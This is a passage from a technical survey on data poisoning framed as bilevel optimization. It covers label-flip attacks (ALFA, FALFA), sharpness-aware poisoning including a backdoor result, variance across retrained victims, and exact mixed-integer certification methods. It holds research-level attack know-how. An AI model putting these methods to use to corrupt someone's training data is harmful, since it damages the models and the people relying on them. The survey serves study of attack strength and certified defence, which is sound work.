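| Pessimistic | 0 | 10,201 | 121 | 4 |
| Minimum norm | 0.25 | 10,201 | 121 | 4 |
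| Optimistic | unbounded | 10,201 | 121 | 4 |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.25 | 1.01 | 16.1 | 3.88 |

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the damage is a continuous function of $\epsilon$ and peaks at about 18.5 near $\epsilon = 0.15$. The peak depends heavily on the penalty $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.0001$ it is about 1,304, and for small $\lambda$ it grows roughly like $1/(8\lambda)$. A worst-case damage figure for a ridge-trained victim therefore means little without the value of $\lambda$.

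Solla and Royset (2026), in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, use this kind of penalty as a computational tool. They study convex training problems that may have several solutions, where the value function can be discontinuous. Their algorithm adds a squared-norm term and a second smoothing term to the inner problem, searches for a stationary point (one where the slope gives no direction of improvement), and then shrinks both terms. They prove that the limit is stationary for the original problem if the trained model is locally unique there and some further conditions hold. In the two-weight example, the best $\epsilon$ under a penalty is close to $\sqrt{2\lambda}$, so as $\lambda$ shrinks it approaches 0, the only point where the trained model isn't unique.

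The pessimistic convention also makes it harder to guarantee that the leader has a best choice. According to *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha, 2025), a best choice exists under the optimistic convention if the functions are smooth, the permitted choices form a closed and bounded region, and the constraints satisfy a regularity condition. The two-weight example breaks the second condition because nothing limits the weights. The pessimistic convention replaces the regularity condition with the stronger requirement that every solution of the inner problem is the limit of solutions for nearby choices of the leader.

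A variant of the earlier jump example shows what goes wrong when training has more than one solution. The victim again chooses $s$ between 0 and 1 to minimize $-xs$, but now the attacker's $x$ must also lie between 0 and 1, and the damage is $s - x$. For any positive $x$ the victim picks $s = 1$, so the damage is $1 - x$. At $x = 0$ every $s$ ties. Under the optimistic convention the victim then picks $s = 1$, and the damage is 1, the best possible for the attacker. Under the pessimistic convention the victim picks $s = 0$ and the damage is 0, so the attacker wants the smallest positive $x$, which doesn't exist. Pujara and Sinha add that the pessimistic problem is effectively a three-level task, because the solver must also search for the least favourable solution that training allows.

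### The minimizer that gradient descent finds

Real victims follow neither convention. They run an algorithm that tends to reach some minimizers rather than others, a tendency called implicit bias. In the two-weight example without poison, both features equal 1, so every gradient step moves both weights by the same amount and never changes the difference $w_1 - w_2$. Gradient descent starting from $(a, b)$ therefore ends at the closest minimizer, where $w_1 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(a - b)$. If it starts from $(0, 0)$, this is the minimum-norm solution.

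The length of training also matters. When $\epsilon = 0.01$, the unique solution does damage of 10,201, but the training loss is very flat in one direction, so gradient descent moves slowly along it. After 1,000 steps from zero with step size 0.5 (on half the squared error), $w_1$ has reached only about $-1.98$, and the damage is 8.9. Stopping early acts much like a ridge penalty with $\lambda = 1/(\text{step size} \times \text{number of steps})$, here 0.002, for which the formula above gives damage of 8.7. An attack that does great damage at the exact solution may therefore need more training than any victim will do.

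Implicit bias also affects the attacker's search, which has to solve the training problem repeatedly as the poison changes. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways to do this. A cold-start solver retrains from the same initial weights after every change to the outer variables. A warm-start solver continues from its current weights, which takes much less computation and is widely used. The two are equivalent if the inner problem is strongly convex and each training run converges. If the inner problem has many minimizers, they can reach very different solutions, and neither generally finds the optimistic or the pessimistic one.

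A model with two weights shows the difference. Suppose the attacker first tries the poison $(1, 0)$ with target $-1$. Training gives the weights $(-1, 2)$ and damage 4. She then moves the poison to $(0, 0)$, where it has no effect on training. A warm-start solver leaves the weights at $(-1, 2)$, since they still fit the clean example perfectly, so it still reports the damage of 4 caused by the first poison. A victim who trains from zero on the final dataset suffers damage of 0.25.

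Vicol and colleagues measured this effect on dataset distillation, which has the same bilevel form as poisoning but a benign goal. The outer problem is to design a few synthetic examples so that a model trained on them does well on a large real dataset. With one synthetic image for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the warm-start model reached 90.8% accuracy on the real data. A new model trained from scratch on the final synthetic image reached 12.9%, barely better than guessing among ten digits. The cold-start solver reached 30.7%. With ten synthetic images, the three figures were 97.5%, 17.1% and 89.1%. The warm-start model had in effect learned from every synthetic image produced during the search.

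These experiments didn't involve an attacker, but a warm-start attack has the same weakness, and the damage it does to its own model isn't a lower bound on the damage to a victim's model. Retraining on the poisoned data before measuring the damage fixes this. *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* (2022) does so in a poisoning test that adds small amounts of noise to some of 45,000 MNIST training images. To compare several bilevel solvers fairly, it trains a linear model on the poisoned data from each solver, using 1,000 steps of gradient descent.

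Approximate gradients also introduce a bias. Computing how a change in the data affects the trained model requires inverting a large matrix of second derivatives, and solvers usually replace the inverse with the first few terms of a series. Vicol and colleagues show that this truncation ignores directions in which the training loss is nearly flat. They used solvers to choose the targets of 13 synthetic points so that a regression trained on them would pass through one real point. Many choices of targets work, and solvers with longer series, and so better gradients, found smaller ones. If the same holds for poisoning, an attacker with crude gradients may change the data more than she needs to, and so overestimate the effort the attack takes.

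### Differentiating through a surface of minimizers

Most theory for gradient-based bilevel solvers assumes a unique trained model. In *Select-then-differentiate*, Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2026) study the case where the minimizers form a smooth, connected surface (a manifold) instead of a single point. Their main theorem is that, under the optimistic convention, the value function can have a gradient even when training has infinitely many solutions. It does if, for each choice the leader makes, exactly one model on the surface is best for the leader.

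The formula resembles the standard one for a unique solution, except that it uses a pseudoinverse. The matrix of second derivatives has no inverse here because the training loss is flat along the surface. The pseudoinverse inverts the matrix in the directions where the loss curves and ignores the flat ones. Ignoring them loses nothing, because at the model on the surface that is best for the leader, a small move along the surface doesn't change the outer value to first order.

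If two of the victim's minimizers tie for most damaging, the value function can have a kink. In a simplified version of the counterexample, the minimizers form a circle of radius 1 and the damage is $\theta w_1$, where the attacker chooses $\theta$. The most damaging model is $(1, 0)$ for positive $\theta$ and $(-1, 0)$ for negative $\theta$, so the optimistic damage is $|\theta|$, which has a kink at 0 where the selected model jumps across the circle. The full counterexample has infinitely many kinks in an arbitrarily small interval, although both objectives are infinitely differentiable. Even when a single minimizer is the most damaging, the value function's gradient can change erratically unless the damage also falls at a quadratic rate as one moves away from that minimizer along the surface of minimizers.

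The assumptions about training require all local minima to lie in a bounded region and belong to one connected surface. Elsewhere, the gradient may be zero only at strict local maxima, which rules out saddle points. Even the two-weight example violates these assumptions, because its line of solutions is infinitely long. A classifier that fits its data perfectly, trained with logistic loss and no penalty on the weights, also violates them, because scaling up its weights always reduces the loss and so no minimizer exists.

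Masiha and colleagues' algorithm samples several models near the surface, keeps the one that is best for the leader, and computes the gradient there. Selection requires many more samples when the surface has many dimensions. One term in the error bound is $N^{-1/k}$ for $N$ sampled models and a surface of dimension $k$, so halving that term for $k = 10$ takes 1,024 times as many models. The bound on the total work to reach accuracy $\delta$ grows roughly like $\delta^{-42-8k}$. For $k = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, that is $10^{50}$ steps before constants. They present this as a worst-case guarantee, not an estimate of running time.

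In practice, the method uses a handful of short training runs. It was tested on choosing mixtures of training data for language models, a helpful use of bilevel optimization. For the Qwen-2-7B model, selecting among candidates before differentiating gave 82.03% on a set of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 68.46% with a single candidate. It isn't clear how much of this gain would carry over to an attacker. Someone who picks a data mixture can also influence which model gets trained, but a poisoner can't influence which minimizer the victim's training run reaches. A gradient of the optimistic damage helps the poisoner find datasets that could do great harm, which may differ from datasets that usually do.

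### One poisoned set, many victims

Neural networks start from random weights, so the same poisoned set can do different amounts of damage in different training runs. In the two-weight example without poison, suppose the victim draws both starting weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The damage then averages 0.75 with a standard deviation of 1, although the data never change. It exceeds 4 in about 1.7% of training runs, so someone who trains 100 victims has about an 82% chance of seeing at least one such run.

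*Witches' Brew* (2020), which poisons image classifiers by a method called gradient matching, lists three sources of randomness in training: the initial weights, the order of the images, and random alterations to the images, such as crops. Because of this randomness, the same poisoned set may work in some training runs and fail in others. The paper retrains several victim models on each poisoned set, computes the share that misclassify the target image as the attacker wants, and averages this share over about ten randomly chosen attack settings.

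*MetaPoison* (2020) separates the randomness of the attacker's search from that of the victim's training. The search for poisoned images is nonconvex, so different random seeds might lead to local optima of different quality. To test this, the paper used different seeds to make six poisoned sets, each meant to make a classifier mistake a particular bird for a dog, and trained 300 victim models on each. The six distributions of the attacker's loss overlapped almost perfectly, and in each one the attack succeeded on about half of the victims. At least for this target, then, the variation in outcomes came mainly from the victims' training rather than the attacker's search. The agreement among the six sets doesn't show that any of them is close to the best possible attack, since all six searches used the same method and could share its shortcomings.

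Suya and colleagues saw the same instability when they flipped labels to attack a neural network that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Error rates varied widely between runs even with the same poisoning ratio, initial weights and batch size, and changing only the initial weights also changed the results a lot. Their own attack retrains the model after each added example, and it became unstable if each round used new initial weights, so they used the same initial weights in every round and trained without batches. This makes the experiment reproducible, but it also means the attacker knows the victim's initial weights.

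An average can also hide differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching to try to get each of 100 CIFAR-10 plane images misclassified as each of the nine other classes. For each of the 900 attacks, they poisoned 1% of the training set and trained eight victim models. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded every time and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

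The categories are rough because there are only eight victims. An attack with a true success rate of 90% succeeds in all eight runs with probability 0.43, so "every time" includes some attacks that would occasionally fail. But the spread is much too large to come from the small number of runs. If every attack had the same 79% success rate, only about 15% of them would succeed in all eight runs.

Xu and colleagues also found that they could predict which images would be hard targets without running an attack. They trained 100 clean models and recorded how often the models classified each image correctly during training. For images that the models consistently got right, attack success was as low as 47.28% for certain target classes, compared with 93.83% for images that the models got right less often. Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate attacks on the hardest targets,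 because an average over random ones overstates what the attack can do. Defenders also have reason to consider the easiest targets, because an attacker who doesn't care which image the system gets wrong will choose an easy one.

### Poisoning for the least affected victim

An attacker who can't control the victim's random seed can try to make poison that works for most seeds. The attacker can train several models with different initial weights or architectures and optimize the average effect, but each added model requires more computation. In *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) propose SAPA, a method that needs less computation. They consider all models whose training loss on the poisoned data is below some threshold, and look for the poisoned set that works best against the most resistant of these models. This is close to the pessimistic convention, except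 that it also considers models that fit the poisoned data slightly less well than the best ones.

Finding the most resistant model exactly is too hard, so SAPA approximates it. The attacker trains one model and computes which change to its weights would weaken the attack fastest. She moves the weights a short distance in that direction, with a radius of 0.05 in all of SAPA's experiments, and optimizes the poison against the shifted model. This step comes from sharpness-aware minimization, a training technique that looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss. An attacker can add it to several existing attacks.

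The targeted-attack experiments added SAPA to gradient matching and trained victim models from scratch. The attacker could alter 1% of the training images. The table shows the limit on changes to each pixel, in brightness levels out of 255, and the success rates in percent, averaged over 50 repetitions.

| Dataset and pixel limit | Gradient matching | With SAPA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 16 levels | 72.9 | 80.1 |
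| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 35.4 | 48.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 levels | 10.3 | 16.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 16 levels | 90.2 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels | 62.1 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 4 levels | 11.3 | 31.6 |

The relative gains are largest when the attacker can change the images only slightly. The 1.4-point gain on CIFAR-100 with 16 levels is within the reported standard errors. SAPA also strengthened other kinds of attack. On CIFAR-10 with 8 levels, it raised the success rate of a backdoor attack, which makes the model misclassify any image that carries a hidden trigger, from 31.5% to 49.3%. When the attacker perturbed every training image to make the data useless for learning, SAPA lowered test accuracy from 21.2% to 10.9%, about the level of guessing.

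SAPA still improves on gradient matching when the victim trains in a way the attacker didn't anticipate. On CIFAR-10 with 16 levels, if the victim uses Cut-Out, which masks part of each training image, success rises to 82.4% for gradient matching and 90.3% with SAPA. It falls to 58.4% and 65.5% if the victim uses Mix-Up, which trains on blends of pairs of images, and to 42.9% and 47.6% with a different architecture, VGG11. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) applies the same idea to recommender systems, where the attacker optimizes against the worst model near a stand-in for the victim so that the injected data will also work on other models.

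He and colleagues optimize for the retrained model that is worst for the attacker, but report averages over repetitions, five of them for the attacks on overall accuracy. Attackers usually want a higher average, but it doesn't show that the most resistant victim has become easier to poison. The approximation also covers only models close to the attacker's. In the two-weight example without poison, the trained model is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and the shift of 0.05 that most reduces the damage lowers it from 0.25 to about 0.20. The most resistant model, $(1, 0)$, has damage 0 but is 0.71 away. In a large network, other training runs may end much further than 0.05 from the attacker's model.

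### Stating the strength of an attack

For a single poisoned set, suppose that several training runs all reach the minimum training loss. Then

$$\text{pessimistic} \le \text{smallest observed} \le \text{mean observed} \le \text{largest observed} \le \text{optimistic}.$$

The largest observed damage is a lower bound on the optimistic worst case, so one successful run shows that a victim can suffer that much. The smallest observed damage is not a lower bound on the pessimistic value, because another run may show less damage. The mean estimates the damage that a victim with a random seed should expect, which lies between the optimistic and pessimistic values. A defender who will train once probably cares most about the mean, and one who trains many models and can't tolerate a single bad one should look at the maximum.

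A reported attack strength should therefore include the rule that selects the trained model. For a convex problem, this may be a penalty and its size, or a tie-breaking convention. An exact solver can also avoid ties by encoding one fixed training run. For a neural network, the rule is the training recipe, including the architecture, how the weights start and how long training lasts. He and colleagues measured 72.9% for gradient matching on CIFAR-10, which is lower than the original paper's figure. They attribute the difference to training for 160 passes over the data instead of the original 40.

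The number of retrainings affects every summary of the results. If a poisoned set really works half the time, as in the *MetaPoison* example, the success rate measured on eight victims has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. The attack will succeed on at least one of the eight 99.6% of the time, and on all eight only 0.4% of the time. The same attack could therefore look nearly certain to succeed or nearly useless, depending on whether someone reports the maximum or the minimum, and adding runs can raise the maximum but never lower it.

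An attack's success rate should be measured on different retrained models from those used to select the poisoned set. Suppose an attacker makes 20 poisoned sets that each work half the time, tests each on eight victim models and reports the best. That set has about a 51% chance of succeeding on at least seven of its eight victims, but its success rate on a fresh set of victims would be about half.

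## Exact solutions of small poisoning problems with discrete choices

Retraining many victims shows how much damage one poisoned set does, but not whether a different set would do more. When the attacker's choices are discrete and the problem is small, a solver can sometimes find an attack and prove that no other attack within the budget is stronger.

### Labels, word counts and categories

Many of the attacker's choices are discrete. A label is $+1$ or $-1$, a word appears in an email two times or three, and a house stands in Camden or in Chelsea. The attacker has no slope to follow from one option to the next and has to search over combinations, whose number grows quickly. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose 5 labels out of 100 to flip, and 1,192,052,400 ways to choose 6. To try them all within an hour, a computer would have to train about 21,000 models per second for 5 labels and 331,000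 for 6.

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, tried to find the best 20 flips among 300 training labels by exhaustive search. They stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. There are more than $7 \times 10^{30}$ combinations, so even at 12,000 models per second, the search would have taken about $2 \times 10^{19}$ years.

Treating a discrete choice as a continuous number and rounding the answer can miss the best attack. In the hinge-loss example with one poisoned point, the damage peaks at $x \approx 1.37$, where it is 1.73. If $x$ is a word count, it must be a whole number. The nearest is 1, which does damage of 1, but $x = 2$ does damage of 1.5. An attacker choosing the count of one word can easily try both values, but with 50 words there are $2^{50}$ ways to round the counts up or down.

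Categorical features cause the same trouble. Regression models usually represent a category by one column per option, with a 1 for the option that applies and 0 for the others. In *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier attacks on regression treated these columns as ordinary numbers and then rounded them. Before rounding, a record could be half Camden and half Chelsea, which nobody could submit. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues instead include the choice of categories in the attacker's problem, using 0-or-1 variables that must sum to 1 for each feature. If a record has three categorical features with 10, 5 and 4 options, there are 200 possible combinations for one record and about $3.5 \times 10^{16}$ for ten, even if the order of the records doesn't matter.

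### Relaxing and rounding a label-flip attack

The attack that Xiao and colleagues designed, called ALFA, begins by replacing the bilevel program with an easier problem. Let $w_0$ be the model trained on the clean data. ALFA looks for a poisoned set $D$ that $w_0$ fits badly but the retrained model fits well:

$$\min_{D} \; \Big[ \min_w L(w; D) - L(w_0; D) \Big].$$

The attacker and the victim now both choose $w$ to minimize $L(w; D)$, so the two levels merge into a single minimization over $D$ and $w$. But the objective no longer measures damage on clean data.

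The merged problem still has a 0-or-1 variable for each label. ALFA lets these variables take any value between 0 and 1, then alternates between training an SVM with the labels fixed and solving a linear program for the labels with the SVM fixed. The values settle after 5 to 10 rounds, and ALFA then flips the labels with the largest values until it has used up the budget. This takes about 3 seconds for 300 examples.

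The printed algorithm for the last step contains a mistake. Its loop stops when the sum of the fractions exceeds the budget, but the linear program already keeps that sum within the budget, so the loop as printed would flip every label. An implementation has to count whole flips instead, or the result exceeds the budget and its damage isn't a lower bound on the worst case.

How much rounding costs depends on the budget constraint. If every flip costs the same, as in all of Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the linear program has a solution without fractions, which flips the labels that help most. If costs differ, fractions appear. Take an SVM with a very small $C$, for which the effects of flips on a test point's score simply add up, and suppose that the attacker has a budget of 4:

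| Label | Cost of flipping | Drop in the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |

Flipping label 1 gives the largest drop per unit of budget, so the solution to the relaxed problem flips all of label 1 and half of label 2, for a drop of 10.5. Rounding the half down leaves only label 1 and a drop of 8. The best attack without fractional flips is to flip labels 2 and 3, for a drop of 10.

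ALFA itself loses optimality elsewhere, in its substitute objective and its alternation. The algorithm starts with the retrained model's losses set to zero, so its first linear program picks the labels that would have the highest loss under the clean model if flipped. These belong to the correctly classified examples furthest from the boundary. ALFA's first selection is therefore almost exactly that of the much simpler "furthest-first" rule, which flips the labels of the examples furthest from the boundary.

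Xiao and colleagues compared furthest-first and ALFA on ten datasets with 100, 200 and 300 training examples, measuring the share of labels each had to flip to push test error to 50%. With a linear SVM, furthest-first needed fewer flips in 12 of the 30 comparisons, and two were ties. On the connect-4 dataset with 300 examples, it needed 21.4% of the labels and ALFA needed 25.2%. In two comparisons on a DNA dataset, even random flipping needed fewer flips than ALFA. So ALFA's later rounds, which always lower the substitute objective, sometimes seem to make the attack worse. With a curved boundary (an RBF kernel), ALFA needed the fewest flips in all 30 comparisons. Each of these percentages is only an upper bound on the smallest share of flipped labels that would push test error to 50%.

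*Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models* (Zhao, An and colleagues, 2017) keeps the two levels separate. Its mixed-integer bilevel program, with discrete labels and continuous weights, flips at most $B$ labels to bring the direction of the trained weights as close as possible to that of a target model. When the goal is to lower accuracy, the target is a model trained with every label flipped. By symmetry, this is the clean model with the sign of every weight reversed.

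Their method relaxes the flips to fractions, moves along a gradient, flips the labels with the largest fractions, and retrains after each step. The gradient is approximate because it treats the influences $\alpha_i$ in $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$ as fixed, the same shortcut that made Mei and Zhu's SVM attack look convex. An example well beyond the margin has influence 0, so the gradient for its label is zero. But if the attacker flips that label, the example becomes badly misclassified and its influence jumps to $C$. The search can detect the effect of such a flip only if its random starting point includes it.

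Zhao and colleagues ran the search 50 times and kept the best result. On the W8a dataset, the method cut the SVM's accuracy on the training set from 90% to 30% by flipping 30% of the labels. It also beat ALFA on the datasets they compared, which proves that ALFA's attacks there were not optimal, though the new attacks may not be optimal either.

*Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data* (Chang, Dobbie and Wicker, 2023) describes FALFA, which adapts ALFA's objective to neural networks trained with cross-entropy loss. If both the clean and the retrained networks are fixed, flipping a label changes the objective by a fixed amount, so choosing the labels is again a linear program. Chang and colleagues note that a standard solver returns a corner of the permitted region, where each label is either flipped or left alone. This holds if the budget is a whole number, but 10% of the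 1,097 labels in their banknote dataset is 109.7, so one label may come out as seven tenths of a flip, and rounding affects at most that label.

The alternation can miss the optimum by much more. Suppose there are two candidate label sets, A and B, each with its own trained model. The objective is $-3$ for set A with A's model, $-5$ for set B with B's model, and 0 for either mismatched pair. A search that reaches set A with A's model stops there and never finds the better pair, because changing only the labels or only the model raises the objective from $-3$ to 0.

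At a budget of 10%, Chang and colleagues found that FALFA and ALFA each ranked among the best attacks on 7 of 10 datasets. On a speech dataset, FALFA cut test accuracy by 11.6 points and ALFA by 6.8, but on a yeast dataset ALFA cut it by 10.4 points and FALFA by 2.3. They computed ALFA's flips with an SVM and FALFA's with a network, so the differences may be partly due to the models. FALFA's main advantage is speed. On its slowest dataset it took 22 seconds on average, compared with 406 for ALFA.

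### Branch and bound

The relaxed optimum is useful even without rounding because it is an upper bound on the strength of any real attack. In the three-label example, it is 10.5, so no real attack can lower the score by more than that. Branch and bound combines such upper bounds with the lower bounds that real attacks provide.

The rounded attack lowers the score by 8, so the best attack lowers it by between 8 and 10.5. The solver then splits the problem according to whether the attacker flips label 1. If she doesn't, her budget covers both of the other labels, and the score drops by 10. This is a real attack, so the lower bound rises to 10. If she does flip label 1, the relaxation still allows half of another label and gives 10.5, so this branch could contain a better attack. Splitting it again on labels 2 and 3 shows that neither fits in the remaining budget of 1. The best real attack in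 this branch therefore lowers the score by 8, and the solver can discard the branch. The upper bound falls to 10, which equals the lower bound, so flipping labels 2 and 3 is optimal.

A solver works the same way on larger problems. Each better attack it finds raises the lower bound, and each relaxation lowers the upper bound on its own branch. The solver discards a branch once its upper bound is no higher than the value of the best attack found so far. If time runs out before the search finishes, the solver still returns its best attack, a certified upper bound, and the gap between the two bounds.

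In the worst case, the solver has to split on every choice, and then it does as much work as exhaustive search. How early it can discard branches depends on how tight the relaxations are. These programs contain many yes-or-no switches. The hinge loss, for example, needs a switch $h$ that is 1 if the loss is positive and 0 otherwise. Let $r$ be 1 minus the margin, and suppose we know that $r$ lies between $-M$ and $M$. The loss $\ell$ then satisfies

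$$r \le \ell \le r + M(1-h), \qquad 0 \le \ell \le Mh.$$

With $h = 1$ these constraints force $\ell = r$, and with $h = 0$ they force $\ell = 0$. A relaxation also permits $h = \tfrac12$. If $r = 0$, the true loss is 0, but the relaxed constraints then allow any loss up to $M/2$, which is 5 for $M = 10$ and 0.5 for $M = 1$. With loose values of $M$, a solver overestimates the possible damage throughout its search and can rule out few candidate attacks.

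Guedes-Ayala and colleagues met this difficulty in ridge regression. They replaced training with the condition that the gradient of the training loss is zero, which produces products of two or three unknowns (a weight times one or two poisoned features). The solver needs limits on every unknown to relax these products, but regression weights have no natural limits, so the team calculated limits from how far the added records can shift a ridge solution. Costa and colleagues report that even with these limits, only toy examples could be solved to global optimality. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues then used a heuristic, which produced higher error than the previous benchmark on all their datasets.

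### A whole training run inside one program

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, by Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), gives the most direct exact method for models trained by gradient descent. The method encodes each step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using a small batch of examples at a time, in a single mixed-integer program with the attacker's choices and the test errors. It doesn't assume that training reaches a minimum.

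In the program, each training example $i$ has a binary variable $s_i$, which is 1 if the attacker changes the example. At most $n$ of these variables may be 1. The label may differ from the original only if $s_i = 1$. If the attacker can also change features, the change may be at most $\epsilon s_i$. In the strongest version, the attacker may replace a chosen example with any point in a bounded region.

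The next part is training. For a linear model with hinge loss, an update with learning rate $\eta$ and batch $B_t$ is

$$w_t = w_{t-1} + \frac{\eta}{|B_t|} \sum_{i \in B_t} h_{t,i}\, y_i x_i,$$

where $h_{t,i}$ is the hinge switch for example $i$ at step $t$. An example with zero loss has no effect on the update. (The paper's printed derivative, $-2yh$ with labels 0 and 1, would leave every example with label 0 without any effect. It should be $(1-2y)h$ and is presumably a misprint.)

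The last part models testing. Each test example has a switch for the predicted class, and the objective counts the wrong predictions. The solver maximizes this count directly, so it needs no smooth substitute for the error rate.

In Sosnin and colleagues' test on the Iris flower dataset, the model trains on 80 examples for four epochs in batches of 20. Training takes 16 updates, and the program needs 320 switches for the hinge loss, 80 for the attacker and 20 for the test predictions. If the attacker changes only labels, every product in a linear model's program involves at least one switch, so linear constraints like those for the hinge loss can represent it exactly. If the attacker changes features, the program also multiplies unknown weights by unknown features, and these products are much harder to relax.

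The program fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples, and a poisoned example takes the same place in its batch as the original. Each dataset then leads to exactly one model, which removes the ties among trained models. But the answer applies only to that training run. Suppose there are three identical examples, each with feature 1 and label $+1$, that training starts at $w = 0$ with learning rate 2, and that each batch holds one example. Without an attack, $w$ becomes 2 after the first step and stays there, because the other two examples already have margin 2. If the attacker flips the first label, $w$ goes to $-2$, then 0, then back to 2, so the final model is unchanged. Flipping the second label also leaves the final $w$ at 2, but flipping the third leaves it at 0.

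The best attack in this example is to flip whichever label comes last. This attack would work only a third of the time against a victim who shuffles the data. The solver's optimum is therefore the worst case for a victim whose random seed the attacker knows. A certificate for one seed may not hold for another.

### What the solver could prove

Sosnin and colleagues tested the method with a linear model on three datasets and gave the solver one hour and eight processor threads per problem.

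| Dataset | Training examples | Test examples | Features | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 80 | 20 | 4 | Replace 8 examples with arbitrary points |
| Diabetes | 320 | 89 | 10 | Change 50 target values by up to 0.5 |
| Halfmoons | 100 | 40 | 2, expanded to 9 | Flip labels |

Halfmoons is an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. A straight line can't separate them, so polynomial features were added before training. The solver proved its attack optimal only for budgets below 6 flips. For 6 or more, it still produced valid certificates, but the best attack it found fell short of the upper bound after an hour.

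Part of this success comes from searching rather than bounding. The method includes a local search that starts from the solver's best attack, swaps a few flipped labels for unflipped ones, and retrains many candidates at once on a graphics processor. For small budgets, such as 4 flips or fewer, the search can try every combination and prove optimality without bounds. Flipping 4 of 100 labels gives 3,921,225 combinations. On Halfmoons, the full method therefore solved the problem for about one more flip than brute force can.

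The Iris tests compare several ways of helping the solver. One solves small auxiliary problems to bound the model's scores on test points, then uses those bounds to tighten the constants $M$. Another keeps the clean examples separate from the attacker's replacements, so that only the replacements have loose constants. Both lowered the upper bound faster but hardly affected the attacks the solver found. The local search found strong attacks quickly and greatly shortened the time needed to prove optimality.

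The solver proved the Diabetes attack optimal even though the attack changes 50 of 320 target values, ten times the largest budget with a proven optimum on Halfmoons. The model is a regression with squared error, and the attacker tries to maximize the average training loss over the whole run. The attack makes the loss oscillate instead of settling.

The structure of this problem probably explains the difference. Squared error has no hinge switches, and each SGD step is linear in the target values, so the weights after any number of steps are too. The attacker's objective is a sum of squares of linear expressions, which is convex. The maximum of a convex function over a region with corners lies at a corner, so an optimal attack moves each chosen value up or down by exactly 0.5. Budget size is therefore a poor guide to how hard a poisoning problem is for an exact solver.

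Looser certificates, which bound the effect of poisoning one training step at a time, gave no guarantee in these experiments (their certified accuracy was 0%). Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the datasets being smaller than those the earlier methods were designed for.

### LabelCert and wide networks

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) presents LabelCert, which uses the same equivalence between infinitely wide networks and SVMs as ScaLabelCert. The SVM's kernel, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how similarly the network's outputs on two inputs respond to small changes in its weights. The SVM may have several optimal sets of influences, but they all give the same predictions, so ties between them don't matter.

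The integer program has three binary variables for each training label. One encodes the label, and the other two encode whether the example's influence is 0, $C$ or in between. The optimality conditions contain products of labels and influences, which linear constraints can represent exactly because the labels are discrete. Twenty labels require 60 binary variables and 400 auxiliary variables for the products, while 50,000 labels would require 150,000 binary and 2.5 billion auxiliary variables. ScaLabelCert handles that many labels by using a $C$ so small that the integer program isn't needed.

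LabelCert therefore suits problems with few labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues apply it to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations, using each node's features and its neighbours. They train on 10 labeled nodes per class, or 20 for the Citeseer citation graph, and find that the method can handle graphs up to about the size of Citeseer or Cora-ML, another citation graph.

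They say that the only alternative, trying every possible change to the labels, is infeasible beyond one or two flips. This is too pessimistic for their two-class graphs. Twenty labels with two options each give $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible labelings, and each one requires solving a small SVM with the same kernel. At a millisecond per SVM, trying them all would take about 17 minutes, so a reader could check the exact results on these graphs without an integer-programming solver. Brute force becomes infeasible with many more labels or classes.

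Exact certification can be sample-wise, where the attacker may choose a different poisoned set for each test node, or collective, where one poisoned set has to serve for the whole test set, as in a real attack. On a two-class version of Cora-ML with 4 of 20 labels flipped, the sample-wise method can't guarantee a single prediction for any of the graph networks, while the collective method guarantees more than 40% of predictions for all the networks shown. An attacker could change any one prediction but not all of them at once, so adding up separate attacks on single targets overstates what one attack can do.

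The table gives the collective results on the same graph. Each figure is the percentage of 50 test predictions that no attack within the budget can change, averaged over five random seeds. GCN, SGC and APPNP are graph networks, and MLP is an ordinary network that ignores the links.

| Model | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.4 | 55.6 | 46.8 |
| SGC | 88.8 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| APPNP | 89.6 | 62.4 | 45.6 |
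| MLP | 66.0 | 44.0 | 40.0 |

The ranking of models changes with both the budget and the dataset. Results vary a lot across seeds, with standard deviations of up to about 12 points for these entries, so small differences between the graph networks mean little. Their advantage over the MLP at one flip is clear.

The most surprising result is that the guaranteed share plateaus as flips are added. For SGC and APPNP, the second flip lowers it by 25.6 and 27.2 points, but the fifth lowers it by only 0.8. For GCN, the fifth flip has no effect. Most architectures show a similar plateau, and Sabanayagam and colleagues don't know its cause. If a heuristic attack had produced the same curve, the explanation would probably be that its search had failed to use the extra flips. An exact method rules this out because it computes the effect of the best possible attack.

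As with ScaLabelCert, these results are exact only for infinitely wide networks. LabelCert replaces the network with its infinite-width limit, which averages over random initial weights. Sosnin and colleagues' SGD program models a real training run exactly, but only for one seed.

### Gaps on small and large problems

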